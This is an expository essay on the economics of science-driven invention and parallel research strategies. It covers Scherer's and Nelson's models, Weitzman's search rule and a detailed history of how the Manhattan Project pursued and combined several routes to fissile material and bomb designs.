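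Patents can also show where science helps most. In *Science as a map in technological search* (2004), Fleming and Olav Sorenson studied about 17,000 US patents granted in May and June 1990. They estimated how strongly each invention's components depended on one another from how freely earlier inventors had recombined components of the same kinds. They then used later citations to compare the usefulness of patents that cited scientific literature with that of patents that didn't.

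Science made little difference when an invention's components were fairly independent, so that an inventor could change one at a time and see whether the result improved. It was associated with more useful inventions when the components were tightly connected, so that changing one upset the others. Fleming and Sorenson argued that theory then works like a map, directing inventors towards promising combinations and away from hopeless ones. The pattern is a correlation, and it may arise because abler inventors both read more science and choose harder problems. But it agrees with the historical cases in which theory saved inventors from useless trials, and it suggests that a lack of theory is the greatest handicap where trial and error works badly.

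### Origins and constraints

Tracing can show that a technology used a piece of knowledge and who produced that knowledge, but it cannot show what had been holding the technology back. A scientific discovery may have been essential to a weapon but available for decades before anyone started to build the weapon. The teams also studied only successful weapons, so they could not compare them with projects that failed because some piece of knowledge was missing.

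About 41% of the events behind the Lance missile, and 60% of those behind the second Minuteman, came after engineering development had begun. Isenson understood that officials had gone ahead with Lance, the C-141 and the Bullpup missile only after being assured that the necessary knowledge was in hand. The assurances were wrong, and the engineers had to solve the remaining problems during development. Since nearly all the events were technological, the late ones suggest that unfinished engineering limited these projects more often than missing science did. This evidence is not conclusive, because a late event did not necessarily delay the project. Engineers may have solved one problem while waiting for a slower one to be solved.

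Similarly, more non-mission research in the decade before an innovation appeared would probably have made little difference, because TRACES found that about 90% of that research was complete by the start of the decade. But the innovators might not have been able to start much sooner without the earlier research, so a lack of science could have held back the innovation for years before any project began.

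A more direct approach is to look at what happens when the supply of science changes. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (2023), by Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and colleagues, estimates how established American firms respond to more public research in the fields relevant to them. It uses swings in federal agencies' research budgets that are partly due to changes in the political make-up of the congressional subcommittees that set them, which have little to do with any particular firm's prospects.

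Additional published research alone had little or no effect on the firms' own research. New PhD scientists helped the firms to innovate, while university inventions tended to replace the firms' own. So a shortage of published science was apparently not these firms' main constraint, though a shortage of people who could use it may have been. This result may not hold for start-ups, and it could easily miss benefits that take 20 or 30 years to arrive.

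## When does it pay to pursue several technical routes at once?

Histories of successful technologies mostly leave out the routes that failed, but a sponsor has to pay for those routes too. How many routes it should fund at once depends on how likely each is to work, what tests and delays cost, and whether the routes tend to fail together. Economists have studied the problem since the late 1950s, mostly with small mathematical models, and have reached different answers largely because they made different assumptions.

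### The chance that at least one route works

If n independent routes each have a chance p of success, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one works is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, Scherer (1966) gave the example of ten routes that each have a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. An extra route helps only if all the others fail, so each one adds less than the one before. The first adds 20 percentage points, and the tenth adds fewer than three.

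By Scherer's reasoning, a sponsor should keep adding routes as long as the extra chance of success from each new route, multiplied by the value of success, is more than the route costs. Suppose success is worth $100 million and each route costs $5 million. The seventh route adds 5.2 percentage points, worth $5.2 million, and the eighth adds only 4.2, so the sponsor should stop at seven. Doubling the value of success to $200 million justifies only three more routes, for a total of ten.

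### Routes that fail together

The formula greatly overstates the chance of success when the routes are correlated, like the two glue recipes that shared a hardener, and the error grows with the number of routes. Suppose ten routes all rest on one assumption, which has an even chance of being true, and each route has a 40% chance of working if it is true. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is just under 50%, compared with 89% if the routes were independent. Going from five routes to ten adds less than 4 percentage points, compared with 22 for independent routes.

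Arora, Hasan and Miles (2025), in *If You Had One Shot*, distinguish an approach, which is a hypothesis about what will solve the problem, from an attempt to carry it out. In their numerical example, approach A has a 50% chance of being viable, approach B has a 40% chance, and an attempt at a viable approach succeeds half the time. Two attempts at A have a 37.5% chance of producing at least one success, while one attempt at each has a 40% chance, so the second attempt should go to B even though B is less likely to be viable.

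Two competing firms with one attempt each would both choose A. If successful firms share the prize equally, a second firm can expect 18.75% of it by joining the first firm at A, but only 17.5% by choosing B. A single firm making both attempts would split them between A and B, because it gains nothing from succeeding twice.

Research on Alzheimer's disease may be a case of such crowding. Nearly 40% of the drug projects companies began between 1998 and 2008 relied on the hypothesis that the protein beta-amyloid causes the disease. Among firms that started only one project in 2007 or 2008, 8 of 18 chose beta-amyloid, compared with 2 of Pfizer's 6 projects. Those numbers are too small to prove much, but Arora and colleagues also examined 49,866 early drug projects from 1996 to 2023. Markets in which the average firm ran more projects tried a wider range of biological targets. Where variety was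 wider, individual projects succeeded less often, but the chance that at least one reached human trials was 20 or 26 percentage points higher (the paper gives both figures). This is a correlation, and diseases with many promising targets may attract both more variety and more success, although the researchers tried to allow for this.

### Duplication between rivals

Competition can also produce too many attempts. The economist Pankaj Tandon argued in 1983 that rivalry draws excessive resources into research. Suppose that, in the $100 million example, any firm may enter by spending $5 million of its own, and successful firms share the prize. Firms will keep entering until the average share falls to about $5 million, which means nineteen firms instead of seven. The extra twelve firms raise the chance of at least one success from 79% to 98.6%, but they also raise total spending from $35 million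 to $95 million.

However, a firm rarely captures all the benefits of its invention. If the public gains much more than the winner earns, even a crowded race may have too few entrants. Nelson warned against "damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

There is a stronger case that rivals choose routes that are too similar. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, accepted that parallel research need not be wasteful, since society usually benefits from a range of projects. But they proved that two firms in a winner-takes-all race choose projects that are more alike than is best for society. If a firm chooses a project less like its rival's, the rival is more likely to succeed when the firm fails. Society gains from this insurance, but the firm doesn't, so it has too little reason to differ. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the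 Direction of Innovation*, found a similar distortion in the choice of problems, with competitors crowding into those that pay best.

A single sponsor can avoid both distortions by limiting the number of teams and giving each a different route, but it still has to notice which assumptions the routes share.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

So far the only question has been whether any route works. In an example that Nelson published in 1961 and Scherer later reworked, every route works eventually, but some are slow and expensive. An air force wants a new fighter and has several designs to choose from. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the tests reveal a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months of development. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months.

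If the air force builds n prototypes at once, the chance that all are poor is 0.6^n. It develops a good one if it has one and a poor one if not, so in millions of dollars and in months,

expected cost = 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6^n

expected time = 40 + 30 × 0.6^n.

The table gives the results for one to five prototypes and for two plans that build some prototypes later. The last column adds $1 million for each month the project takes, Nelson's assumed cost of delay.

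| Plan | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Five at once | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |
| Up to three in sequence | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |
| Two at once, then two more if both are poor | 83.7 | 51.1 | 134.8 |

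Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one. The second costs $10 million, but it reduces the chance of having to develop a poor design from 60% to 36%, which saves $12 million on average. With Nelson's cost of delay, building three at once is the best purely parallel plan, and it remains the best as long as a month's delay costs between about $650,000 and $2.2 million.

Each additional prototype saves less time than the one before. The second saves 7.2 months, the third 4.3, the fourth 2.6 and the fifth 1.6. The result also depends on prototypes being cheap. If each cost $30 million, a second would raise the expected cost by $18 million and would be worth building only if a month's delay cost at least $2.5 million.

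Nelson compared parallel plans only with a single prototype. Scherer pointed out that the air force could instead build one prototype, develop it if it is good, and otherwise drop it and build another. With a limit of three prototypes, this sequence costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. It is better than all of them if a month's delay costs less than about $510,000.

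The last row of the table combines the two methods. The air force starts with two prototypes and builds two more only if both are poor. This takes almost exactly as long as building two and accepting the result, but costs $4.3 million less. It also beats building three at once when delay costs $1 million a month. So a sponsor can gain by keeping some designs in reserve, even when it is in a hurry.

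### Paying for speed

Scherer's correction restored the time-cost tradeoff, in which a sponsor must spend more to finish a project sooner. He and Merton Peck had proposed it in a 1962 book on weapons development. They thought a sponsor could save time by assigning more people, by starting one step before tests on the previous one had finished, or by running several routes at once, as the US government did in the atomic bomb project. Each method brings diminishing returns, so each further month saved costs more than the one before.

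General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, disagreed. He told Scherer in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Speeding up a very slow project can save money, because it then pays for staff and buildings for less time, and Peck and Scherer had allowed for this. But once a sponsor has cut out that waste, going even faster should cost more.

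How much a sponsor should spend to finish sooner depends on what the finished technology would be worth to it. The cost of delay is the benefits the technology would have brought in the meantime, and Scherer criticised Nelson for treating it as a fixed monthly charge instead. The sponsor should therefore keep spending on speed until saving another month would cost as much as a month of those benefits is worth. Urgent or very valuable projects justify more parallel routes, while a university laboratory with a modest problem can sensibly try one idea at a time.

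### How much early tests reveal

In Nelson's example, a $10 million test fully reveals whether a design is good. Real tests reveal less, and the case for parallel prototypes depends on how much they reveal. Klein's *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962) drew on about fifty RAND case studies of military projects. He found that testing an early model of a jet engine's new components might cost $5 million to $15 million and allow much better predictions than a design study. Engineers could still run into serious problems after spending $150 million, but it was usually fairly clear which engines were good by the time the sponsor had paid a third to a half of the total cost.

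Klein also examined 35 forecasts of when eight missiles would be ready, and found that the errors shrank fairly steadily as development went on. He argued that, because the early months of a project are cheap, a sponsor's knowledge must improve even faster relative to spending than relative to time. In almost all the most successful programmes he studied, developers tested rough hardware early and tried several approaches to the hardest problems.

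Scherer was more cautious in a comment published with the paper. He agreed that developers soon learn whether a design is technically feasible, but his own data suggested that they learn about reliability, operating costs and military usefulness much later. A contest between prototypes may therefore pick a fast aircraft that keeps breaking down. He also pointed to two drawbacks that Nelson's example leaves out. Parallel routes spread the best engineers thinly and give managers more options to evaluate, and Scherer had seen projects delayed because managers could not keep up.

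Scherer and Klein also disagreed about how unpredictable development is. Scherer guessed that unforeseeable and unavoidable technical problems caused less than 30% of the overruns in time and cost that he had studied, and that the rest came from causes such as optimistic bids and changes of plan. If he was right, better planning could replace some of the parallel work. Klein replied that he would need much more evidence. He had read dozens of reports in which expert committees mostly told officials that nobody could know until development had gone further. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, by William Abernathy and Richard Rosenbloom, treats this kind of learning as a separate benefit of parallel work, because a manager who keeps two routes open gets better information for the final choice as well as protection against failure.

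### Spreading long shots over time

When each route is very unlikely to work, a sponsor may need dozens or hundreds of trials. Scherer calculated how to schedule them if each has a 1% chance of success, which is roughly the chance when drug researchers test molecules in animals. He assumed that a trial costs $1,000 and takes a year, that the first success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25, and that future money is discounted at 6% a year. He then looked for the most profitable number of trials if the sponsor ran them all at once, or in two to four equal yearly batches with no new batch after a success.

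| Yearly batches | Trials per batch | Most trials in total | Chance of success | Average duration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 66% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 87 | 174 | 83% | 1.42 |
| 3 | 74 | 222 | 89% | 1.70 |
| 4 | 66 | 264 | 93% | 1.92 |

A sponsor that runs trials in batches can plan more of them because it often won't need the later ones. Two batches were much more profitable than one, but a third or fourth added little. A sponsor facing many long shots should therefore still run a large number in parallel, while holding some back. If success brought $7,500 a year or less, none of these schedules made a profit.

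The batches can differ in size. In his 1966 paper Scherer took 60 trials, each with a 5% chance of success, and found that the cheapest way to spread them over six periods was to run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17. On average the sponsor pays for about 23 trials and waits nearly three periods, compared with 60 trials and one period if all of them run at once. Running ten trials in every period would cost only slightly more, so the exact pattern matters little.

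### When some successes are worth far more than others

All these calculations assume that one success is enough. But many inventions that work earn little, while a few are extremely profitable. In studies that Scherer cites, the top tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of the total profits, depending on the sample.

He modeled this as a dartboard with 100 cells, each holding a prize, where every research project is a dart that lands at random. Half the prizes are worth less than about $1,000, but the largest prize on a board averaged $334,532 across the 40 boards he generated. Hitting the same cell again adds nothing, much as a second, nearly identical drug adds little.

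The best number of darts depended strongly on their price. At $4,000 or less per dart, it paid to throw at least 100, the most that Scherer tried. At $6,000 the best result came from 50 darts, and at $8,000 from 20. With perfect aim, he would have thrown only 22 darts at $6,000 and 19 at $8,000. The exact numbers are unreliable, because a few lucky hits decided the results even after 40 boards. Scherer was confident only that the best number lies between 15 and 40 when the average project barely breaks even. But the model shows why sponsors may want to continue after a first success when results vary greatly in value. Correlation is harmful here too, because a firm that keeps aiming at the same part of the board gets more duplicates.

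### Which route to try first

A sponsor who can run only one test at a time has to choose an order. Weitzman (1979) solved this problem for independent options in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. Each option has a testing cost and a range of possible rewards, and the sponsor can stop at any time and take the best reward found so far.

Weitzman's solution gives each option a score, its reservation price. This is the value z of a reward already in hand that would make the searcher indifferent between keeping it and testing the option. Lecture slides titled *Optimal Search and One-Sided Search* (2015) derive the condition. If testing takes no time, it reduces to

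testing cost = average of (reward − z), counting rewards below z as zero.

The searcher tests the option with the highest score first and stops when the best reward found is at least as high as every remaining score.

Suppose a safe route costs $10 million to test and is equally likely to be worth $60 million or $100 million. A risky route costs $20 million to test and has a 20% chance of being worth $300 million, but is otherwise worthless. After testing costs, the safe route is worth $70 million on average and the risky one $40 million. But the safe route's score is $80 million, since 10 = 0.5 × (100 − 80), and the risky route's is $200 million, since 20 = 0.2 × (300 − 200), so the sponsor should test the risky route first. If the risky route succeeds, the sponsor can skip the safe test, whereas a sponsor that starts with the safe route will want to test the risky one whatever the result.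 Starting with the risky route is worth $96 million on average, against $94 million for the other order. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of work on Weitzman's problem, describes a similar case where the option with the higher average, lower cost and lower risk should come second.

If every success is worth the same amount, the score is that amount minus the ratio of testing cost to chance of success. The sponsor should then start with the route that has the lowest ratio. For example, a $1 million test with a 10% chance should come before an $8 million test with a 50% chance. The cheaper test usually fails, but it is worth trying first because a success would make the expensive one unnecessary.

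Weitzman's rule assumes that the searcher must test an option before using it. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) showed that the best order of testing and the best point to stop can both change if the searcher may take an option untested, as a firm does when it builds a factory without a pilot plant. Weitzman also assumed that testing one option reveals nothing about the others, which is often untrue in research.

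### Learning from failure

Engineers have a reason to try routes one at a time if each failure helps them choose or improve the next attempt. Suppose the first route has a 20% chance of success and each failure raises the next route's chance by 10 percentage points. Trying up to three routes in sequence gives a 66% chance of at least one success. Trying three at once gives a 49% chance, because all three start before any failure can improve the others. The parallel plan is still faster, so a sponsor with an urgent deadline might prefer it.

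Teams working at the same time can also learn from one another, and Scherer noted that this strengthens the case for parallel search. To learn from one another, they need to share results quickly. Teams competing for a prize may be reluctant to share, and teams that share everything may end up with the same assumptions.

Learning becomes more important when a project faces unforeseeable uncertainty, meaning factors that nobody could have listed at the start. Sommer and Loch simulated such projects in *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*. They represented a project as a landscape in which each point is a possible design and its height is the payoff. The team improves its design step by step, always moving uphill. When many parts of the design affect one another, the landscape has many peaks, and the team may get stuck on a low one.

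If the team knows all the relevant factors, it can run several trials from different starting points and keep the best result. More complex projects then justify more parallel trials. But if the team is unaware of some factors, its trials won't account for them. Sommer and Loch found that the best number of trials may then fall as complexity rises, because the team learns less from each trial about how the design will perform in use. They preferred trial and error, in which the team changes its plans and even its goals as it learns, whenever the team faced unforeseeable uncertainty and could not test designs under realistic conditions.

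De Meyer, Loch and Pich (2006), in *Management of Novel Projects under Conditions of High Uncertainty*, attribute the result to how the parts of a project interact. In a simple project, a good choice about one part remains good even if the team has missed something elsewhere, but in a complex project, one missing factor can make all the other choices irrelevant. They suggest that a team that may be missing such a factor should first learn enough that its understanding of the project is fairly stable, and only then start parallel trials.

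One of their cases is Circored, a plant that used hot hydrogen to turn iron ore into briquettes of iron. The engineers had made detailed lists of risks before construction started in 1997. When they started up the plant in 1999, few of the listed problems occurred, but others appeared one after another. The engineers had to fix one part before they could find out what was wrong with the next, and the plant finally worked in 2001. A second plant built alongside it would have been very expensive, and would probably have had unexpected problems of its own. But rival companies were trying other technologies for the same purpose, without success, so the industry as a whole was searching in parallel.

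Sommer and Loch's evidence comes from a simulation, so it shows what can happen under their assumptions, not how often it happens. Their results are also compatible with using parallel search under unforeseeable uncertainty if trials are cheap and realistic.

### Conditions that favour parallel search

Parallel search is most likely to pay when:

- a month's delay costs a lot compared with an extra test;
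- early tests are cheap compared with full development and reveal the qualities that will matter in use;
- each route is unlikely to work, but success would be valuable enough to pay for many failures;
- the routes rest on different assumptions;
- a failure on one route would do little to improve the others, or the teams can share what they learn as they go;
- the sponsor already knows the main factors that affect success;
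- there are enough skilled engineers for every route, and managers have time to compare the results.

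## What did the Manhattan Project gain from its parallel routes?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, met some of the conditions that favour parallel search but not others. Its leaders thought delay could be disastrous because Germany might get the bomb first, and they had several routes that relied on quite different technologies. But they could learn little from small-scale tests about how a full-size factory would perform, and they didn't know all the factors that mattered. Nelson used the project as an example when he recommended parallel development in 1959. The project has since become the standard model of a crash programme, a large, urgent project that puts speed before cost. People who want such a programme for AI often cite it.

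### What scientists knew in 1942

In late 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Physicists soon realised that each split releases energy and more neutrons, which could split further atoms in a chain reaction. By 1941 they knew of two materials that might sustain an explosive reaction. One was uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers would have to separate it by its slightly lower mass. The other was plutonium, a new element that they would have to make from ordinary uranium in a nuclear reactor and then extract chemically.

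Scientists were much less sure about quantities. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes a meeting in Chicago in October 1942. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who had just taken charge of the project, asked how accurately the scientists could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected an error of 25% or 50%, but they told him the estimate was correct to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready to serve between ten and a thousand guests. He could not sensibly plan the size of the factories, but decided to start building them anyway.

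*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history, reports that theorists roughly doubled their estimate of the fissile material needed for a bomb during 1942. In July 1943 the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, warned that it would need three times as much as previously estimated. When Groves took over, no one had yet produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team achieved one in Chicago on 2 December 1942, the day after Groves had told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works.

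### Which routes to build

There were four main ways to separate the lighter form of uranium from the heavier one. In gaseous diffusion, pumps force a uranium gas through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules pass through slightly faster. In electromagnetic separation, magnets bend the paths of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms' paths bend more. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules move outwards. In thermal diffusion, the lighter form collects near the hot wall of a tall column.

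Experts repeatedly changed their minds about which route was best. In 1940 many of them favoured the centrifuge. In July 1941 a British committee, whose report did much to persuade the Americans that a bomb was practical, recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the other three methods, along with plutonium. By the middle of 1942 American researchers were having so much trouble making a barrier for gaseous diffusion that the method had lost priority. That autumn the project's scientific committee considered relying entirely on electromagnetic separation, but James Conant, the chemist who worked as Bush's deputy, talked it out of this. A few weeks later reviewers led by the chemical engineer Warren Lewis put gaseous diffusion first again and doubted that the electromagnetic method could produce enough uranium to matter. A sponsor that backed only the current favourite would have chosen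 a different factory depending on when it decided. Three of the four routes that the British committee dismissed eventually contributed to the bombs.

Conant had explained in May 1942 why he wanted to keep several routes open. Five methods looked equally promising, but he expected unforeseen delays to make some of them six months or a year slower than others. Anyone who dropped two or three might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". This argument applies even if every route is certain to work. Suppose each method is equally likely to finish at any time in a given year, independently of the others. The fastest of n methods then finishes, on average, after

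12 ÷ (n + 1) months.

A single method takes six months on average, the faster of two takes four, and the fastest of five takes two.

In November 1942, Groves and his military committee cancelled the centrifuge, because parts of the trial machine kept failing from severe vibration, and sent the other three leading routes directly to full-scale construction. Workers built the electromagnetic and gaseous diffusion plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the main plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. Unlike the air force in Nelson's fighter example, Groves had no cheap test to decide between the routes, so he paid for rival factories. His rule was that if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both, because time mattered more than money.

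Histories of the project disagree about the number of routes, mainly because they count different things. Lenfle counts seven methods of separating uranium that scientists had identified by 1941, three of which the project finally used. The historian Alex Wellerstein's encyclopedia article (in *The Manhattan Project*) lists only the four main methods. Gosling also counts four routes under consideration in May 1942, but his are three separation methods and plutonium. Conant's five were almost certainly the same three methods plus two kinds of plutonium reactor, one using graphite to slow the neutrons and the other using heavy water, although Lenfle takes all five to be separation methods. The table shows what became of the main routes, with costs to the end of 1945 from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

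| Route | Outcome | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Cancellation in November 1942 | No separate figure |
| Thermal diffusion | Late addition in 1944; first step in enriching uranium | 16 |
| Gaseous diffusion | Second step in enriching uranium | 512 |
| Electromagnetic separation | Final step in enriching uranium | 478 |
| Plutonium from graphite reactors at Hanford | Material for the July 1945 test and the Nagasaki bomb | 390 |
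| Heavy water for another type of reactor | Backup that saw little wartime use | 27 |

Uranium and plutonium made a good pair of routes because their difficulties were different. Scientists understood uranium-235 fairly well but found it extremely hard to separate. Plutonium was much easier to separate, since it is chemically different from uranium, but they knew almost nothing about it. Failing to make the barriers needed to separate uranium by diffusion would therefore have been little evidence that plutonium would fail too. The routes' chances of success were still partly correlated, because all of them depended on the untested theory that a fast chain reaction would release a lot of energy before the material blew itself apart.

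### Building before the research was complete

Groves also saved time by overlapping research, plant design and construction, instead of waiting for results from the laboratory and then from a pilot plant. At Oak Ridge, builders broke ground for the electromagnetic plant in February 1943, a month before the design was final. They began constructing the main gaseous diffusion building that September, before anyone could make a satisfactory barrier for it.

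Because the work overlapped, problems appeared in expensive machinery instead of in a pilot plant. When operators started the first electromagnetic units in late 1943, the vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils. Groves had to shut down the first unit and send its coils back to the manufacturer. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late, and their output was still well below expectations. These failures made the parallel routes more valuable, because Groves could not know which factory would have the worst problems.

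The plutonium route did have a pilot reactor, at Oak Ridge, though its construction overlapped with work on the main plant at Hanford. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago research, saw no need for a reactor at Oak Ridge, but DuPont's engineers insisted on one. It began running in November 1943. Chemists at the pilot plant found that the process they had chosen for extracting plutonium was unsuitable for the later step of concentrating it. Another process they had already studied did work for that step, so Hanford used the first process for extraction and the second for concentration. By April 1944, the pilot reactor had also supplied the plutonium samples that exposed a fatal flaw in one bomb design. Los Alamos received no plutonium from Hanford until February 1945, so without the pilot reactor it might have discovered the flaw about ten months later.

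DuPont's caution helped again when the first Hanford reactor started up in September 1944. The reactor ran well for about three hours, then slowly lost power until it stopped. It restarted the next morning but lost power again. Xenon, a by-product of fission, was absorbing neutrons faster than the reactor could produce them. DuPont had built the reactor with extra fuel tubes, though some scientists complained that this was too careful. The operators could now fill those tubes to overcome the xenon. This was the kind of unforeseeable problem that Sommer and Loch had in mind, but spare capacity within a single design solved it, whereas a second reactor of the same design would not have.

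### The crisis of 1944

A bomb required a material and a way to set it off, and the project had alternatives for each. The simplest design was the "gun", which fired one piece of material into another. Los Alamos gave it priority because engineers had long experience with guns and the design seemed likely to work with either uranium or plutonium. A small group worked on a second design, implosion, in which explosives would squeeze the material from all sides. A third, a much more powerful fusion bomb, was a long-term project that nobody expected to finish during the war.

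The plutonium gun failed first. Some plutonium atoms split by themselves and release neutrons, which can start the chain reaction before the two pieces have come together. Scientists had measured the rate of this splitting in tiny samples from a particle accelerator and thought they could cope with it. But the rate was five times as high in samples from the pilot reactor, which reached Los Alamos in April 1944. Further measurements confirmed the result, and on 17 July the project's leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun.

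The uranium gun still looked sound, but there was hardly any uranium-235 to put in it. The electromagnetic plant was producing too little, and the gaseous diffusion plant still lacked good barriers. The British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, had given up on it by then. The project was spending $100 million a month and, as Lenfle puts it, had a material without a design (plutonium) and a design without a material (the uranium gun).

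Having two routes at each stage had therefore not guaranteed that any combination would work. Two materials and two designs made four possible bombs, but the managers had put most of their effort into the two that used the gun. The plutonium version had now failed, and the other lacked uranium. Implosion remained available because a few people had kept working on it as a low-priority backup, at little cost. It had started to look more promising after the mathematician John von Neumann visited Los Alamos in late 1943 and suggested improvements.

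### Switching, adding and combining routes

Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, took about two weeks to reorganise the laboratory around implosion. He set up new divisions, each responsible for a particular problem, and moved people to them from work on the gun, which by then needed mostly routine engineering. The day after the decision to stop work on the plutonium gun, he wrote to Groves that for the next month the laboratory should be able to return to it without losing more than a month's work, in case the measurements were wrong. He therefore wanted to keep the people and equipment needed to resume it.

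The uranium side of the project benefited from outside work by Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy. He had continued to develop thermal diffusion after the bomb project's leaders decided it would take too long. President Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb project, and Groves had not kept up with its work. In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer pointed out that even if Abelson's method could enrich uranium only slightly, its output would be a better raw material for the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant with 2,142 columns, compared with Abelson's hundred. The route had survived only because the Navy had funded it separately, out of its own interest in powering submarines.

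The engineers then ran the three uranium plants in series. According to Wellerstein, thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.72% to 0.86%, gaseous diffusion raised it to 23%, and the electromagnetic plant completed the enrichment. Material at 0.86% contains about a fifth more uranium-235 than the same weight of natural uranium. The thermal diffusion plant, which cost less than 1% of the project's budget, could therefore raise the output of the other two, much more expensive plants, provided they could process as much material as before.

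Lenfle concludes that the theory of parallel search was too narrow, because Nelson and later writers pictured managers picking the best from a fixed set of routes. The leaders of the Manhattan Project also moved people between routes, added a route they had earlier rejected, and combined rival routes. Lenfle thinks combining the uranium plants "very probably saved the uranium path to the bomb".

That may well be right, but he draws too sharp a line between pure competition before the summer of 1944 and combination after it. By Gosling's account, the planners had already decided in late summer 1943 to enrich the uranium partly by gaseous diffusion and finish it in the electromagnetic plant, because they did not expect the upper part of the gaseous diffusion plant to work well. The 1944 crisis added a third plant to this combination and made the combination much more important.

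The plants could work together because they all produced uranium with a higher share of uranium-235, so one plant's output could be the next plant's input. The gun and implosion designs could not be combined this way, and Oppenheimer could at most move staff from one to the other. Combining routes also required managers who understood all of them. The project was so secret that few people did, and even Groves could easily miss an opportunity, as his ignorance of the Navy's progress shows.

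### How much the parallel routes gained

The two materials were ready at almost the same time. Los Alamos tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945, and the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. In hindsight, either material alone might have produced a first bomb in the summer of 1945. Nobody could have relied on that in 1942, or even in the summer of 1944, when implosion looked unlikely to work and the uranium plants were having problems.

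Plutonium, the second bomb material, made a large difference to the number of bombs. In August 1944 Groves told the Army's chief of staff to expect one uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of the year. On that schedule, a project without plutonium would have had a single bomb in August. It might have done somewhat better if it had put Hanford's money and staff into uranium instead, but money alone would not necessarily have fixed the diffusion barriers any sooner.

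This insurance was expensive, with Hanford, the pilot plutonium works and the heavy water plants costing about $444 million, or 23% of the project's total cost. But a few months' delay could have made the whole investment useless for the war. Wellerstein notes that the project only just produced its bombs before a planned American invasion of Japan.

### Where the money went

The project cost about $1.89 billion to the end of 1945, in the prices of the time. Gosling's figure is higher, about $2.2 billion, and may cover a longer period or more kinds of spending. Of the lower figure, Oak Ridge took 63%, Hanford 21%, Los Alamos only 4%, and research and development elsewhere another 4%. The historian Wellerstein, in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), adds that nearly three-quarters of the money went on plant, which he takes to mean mostly construction and other one-off costs, and the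 rest on operations. He suggests that the project was more a matter of industrial production than of scientific research.

Spending shows where most of the work was, but is a poor guide to what was holding the project back. Development generally costs far more than research, so these shares would look much the same whether the science or the factories were causing the delay. Los Alamos was cheap, but without the implosion method developed there, the $390 million spent at Hanford would have contributed nothing to the war.

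The dates show that the production of material, which was mainly an engineering problem, limited progress for most of the project. Los Alamos settled the design of the uranium bomb in February 1945, and by then it mainly needed uranium. It settled the implosion design for the plutonium bomb around the beginning of March, but plutonium did not start arriving in quantity until May. A complete theory of implosion in 1944 might have saved some weeks of testing, but it could not have brought the July test forward by much, because there would have been too little plutonium.

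### Was the science finished?

Many accounts treat the bomb as a scientific achievement that engineers then put into practice. The Chemical Engineer's *History of Nuclear Engineering Part 2* reports that the physicists expected to do all the development and design and leave only the construction to engineers. Wellerstein partly blames secrecy for the popular emphasis on physics. After the war, officials could publish the physics because scientists in other countries already knew much of it, but kept secret the chemistry, metallurgy and factory methods, which had been harder to work out. Los Alamos had roughly equal numbers of physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers.

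The Manhattan Project still had scientific problems to solve after 1942, as well as engineering ones. Gillier and Lenfle (2019), in *Experimenting in the Unknown*, studied the experiments behind the implosion bomb and found that the researchers knew almost nothing about how implosion would behave. They also lacked theory, adequate instruments and an existing organisation suited to the work. The physicists at Los Alamos knew a great deal about atomic nuclei, but much of this problem concerned the flow of matter under pressure, which was less familiar to them. They studied the same question with several overlapping kinds of experiment, partly as a form of parallel search and partly so that each method could check the others.

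Some of the disagreement is about whether to call this work science or technology. The measurement that ended work on the plutonium gun was a surprising new fact about nature. But it concerned one material, and designers wanted it for one device, so Project Hindsight's teams would probably have classed it as technology. Under the definition of science that requires general knowledge, much of the wartime research is borderline, as wind-tunnel data are.

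The plutonium case also shows that scientists sometimes had to wait for engineers. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium from a reactor might contain a troublesome second isotope, but nobody could measure how much until a reactor had made some, so more theorists would not have helped. Starting a reactor six months earlier might have helped, because Los Alamos would have known sooner that it had to master implosion.

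### The German project

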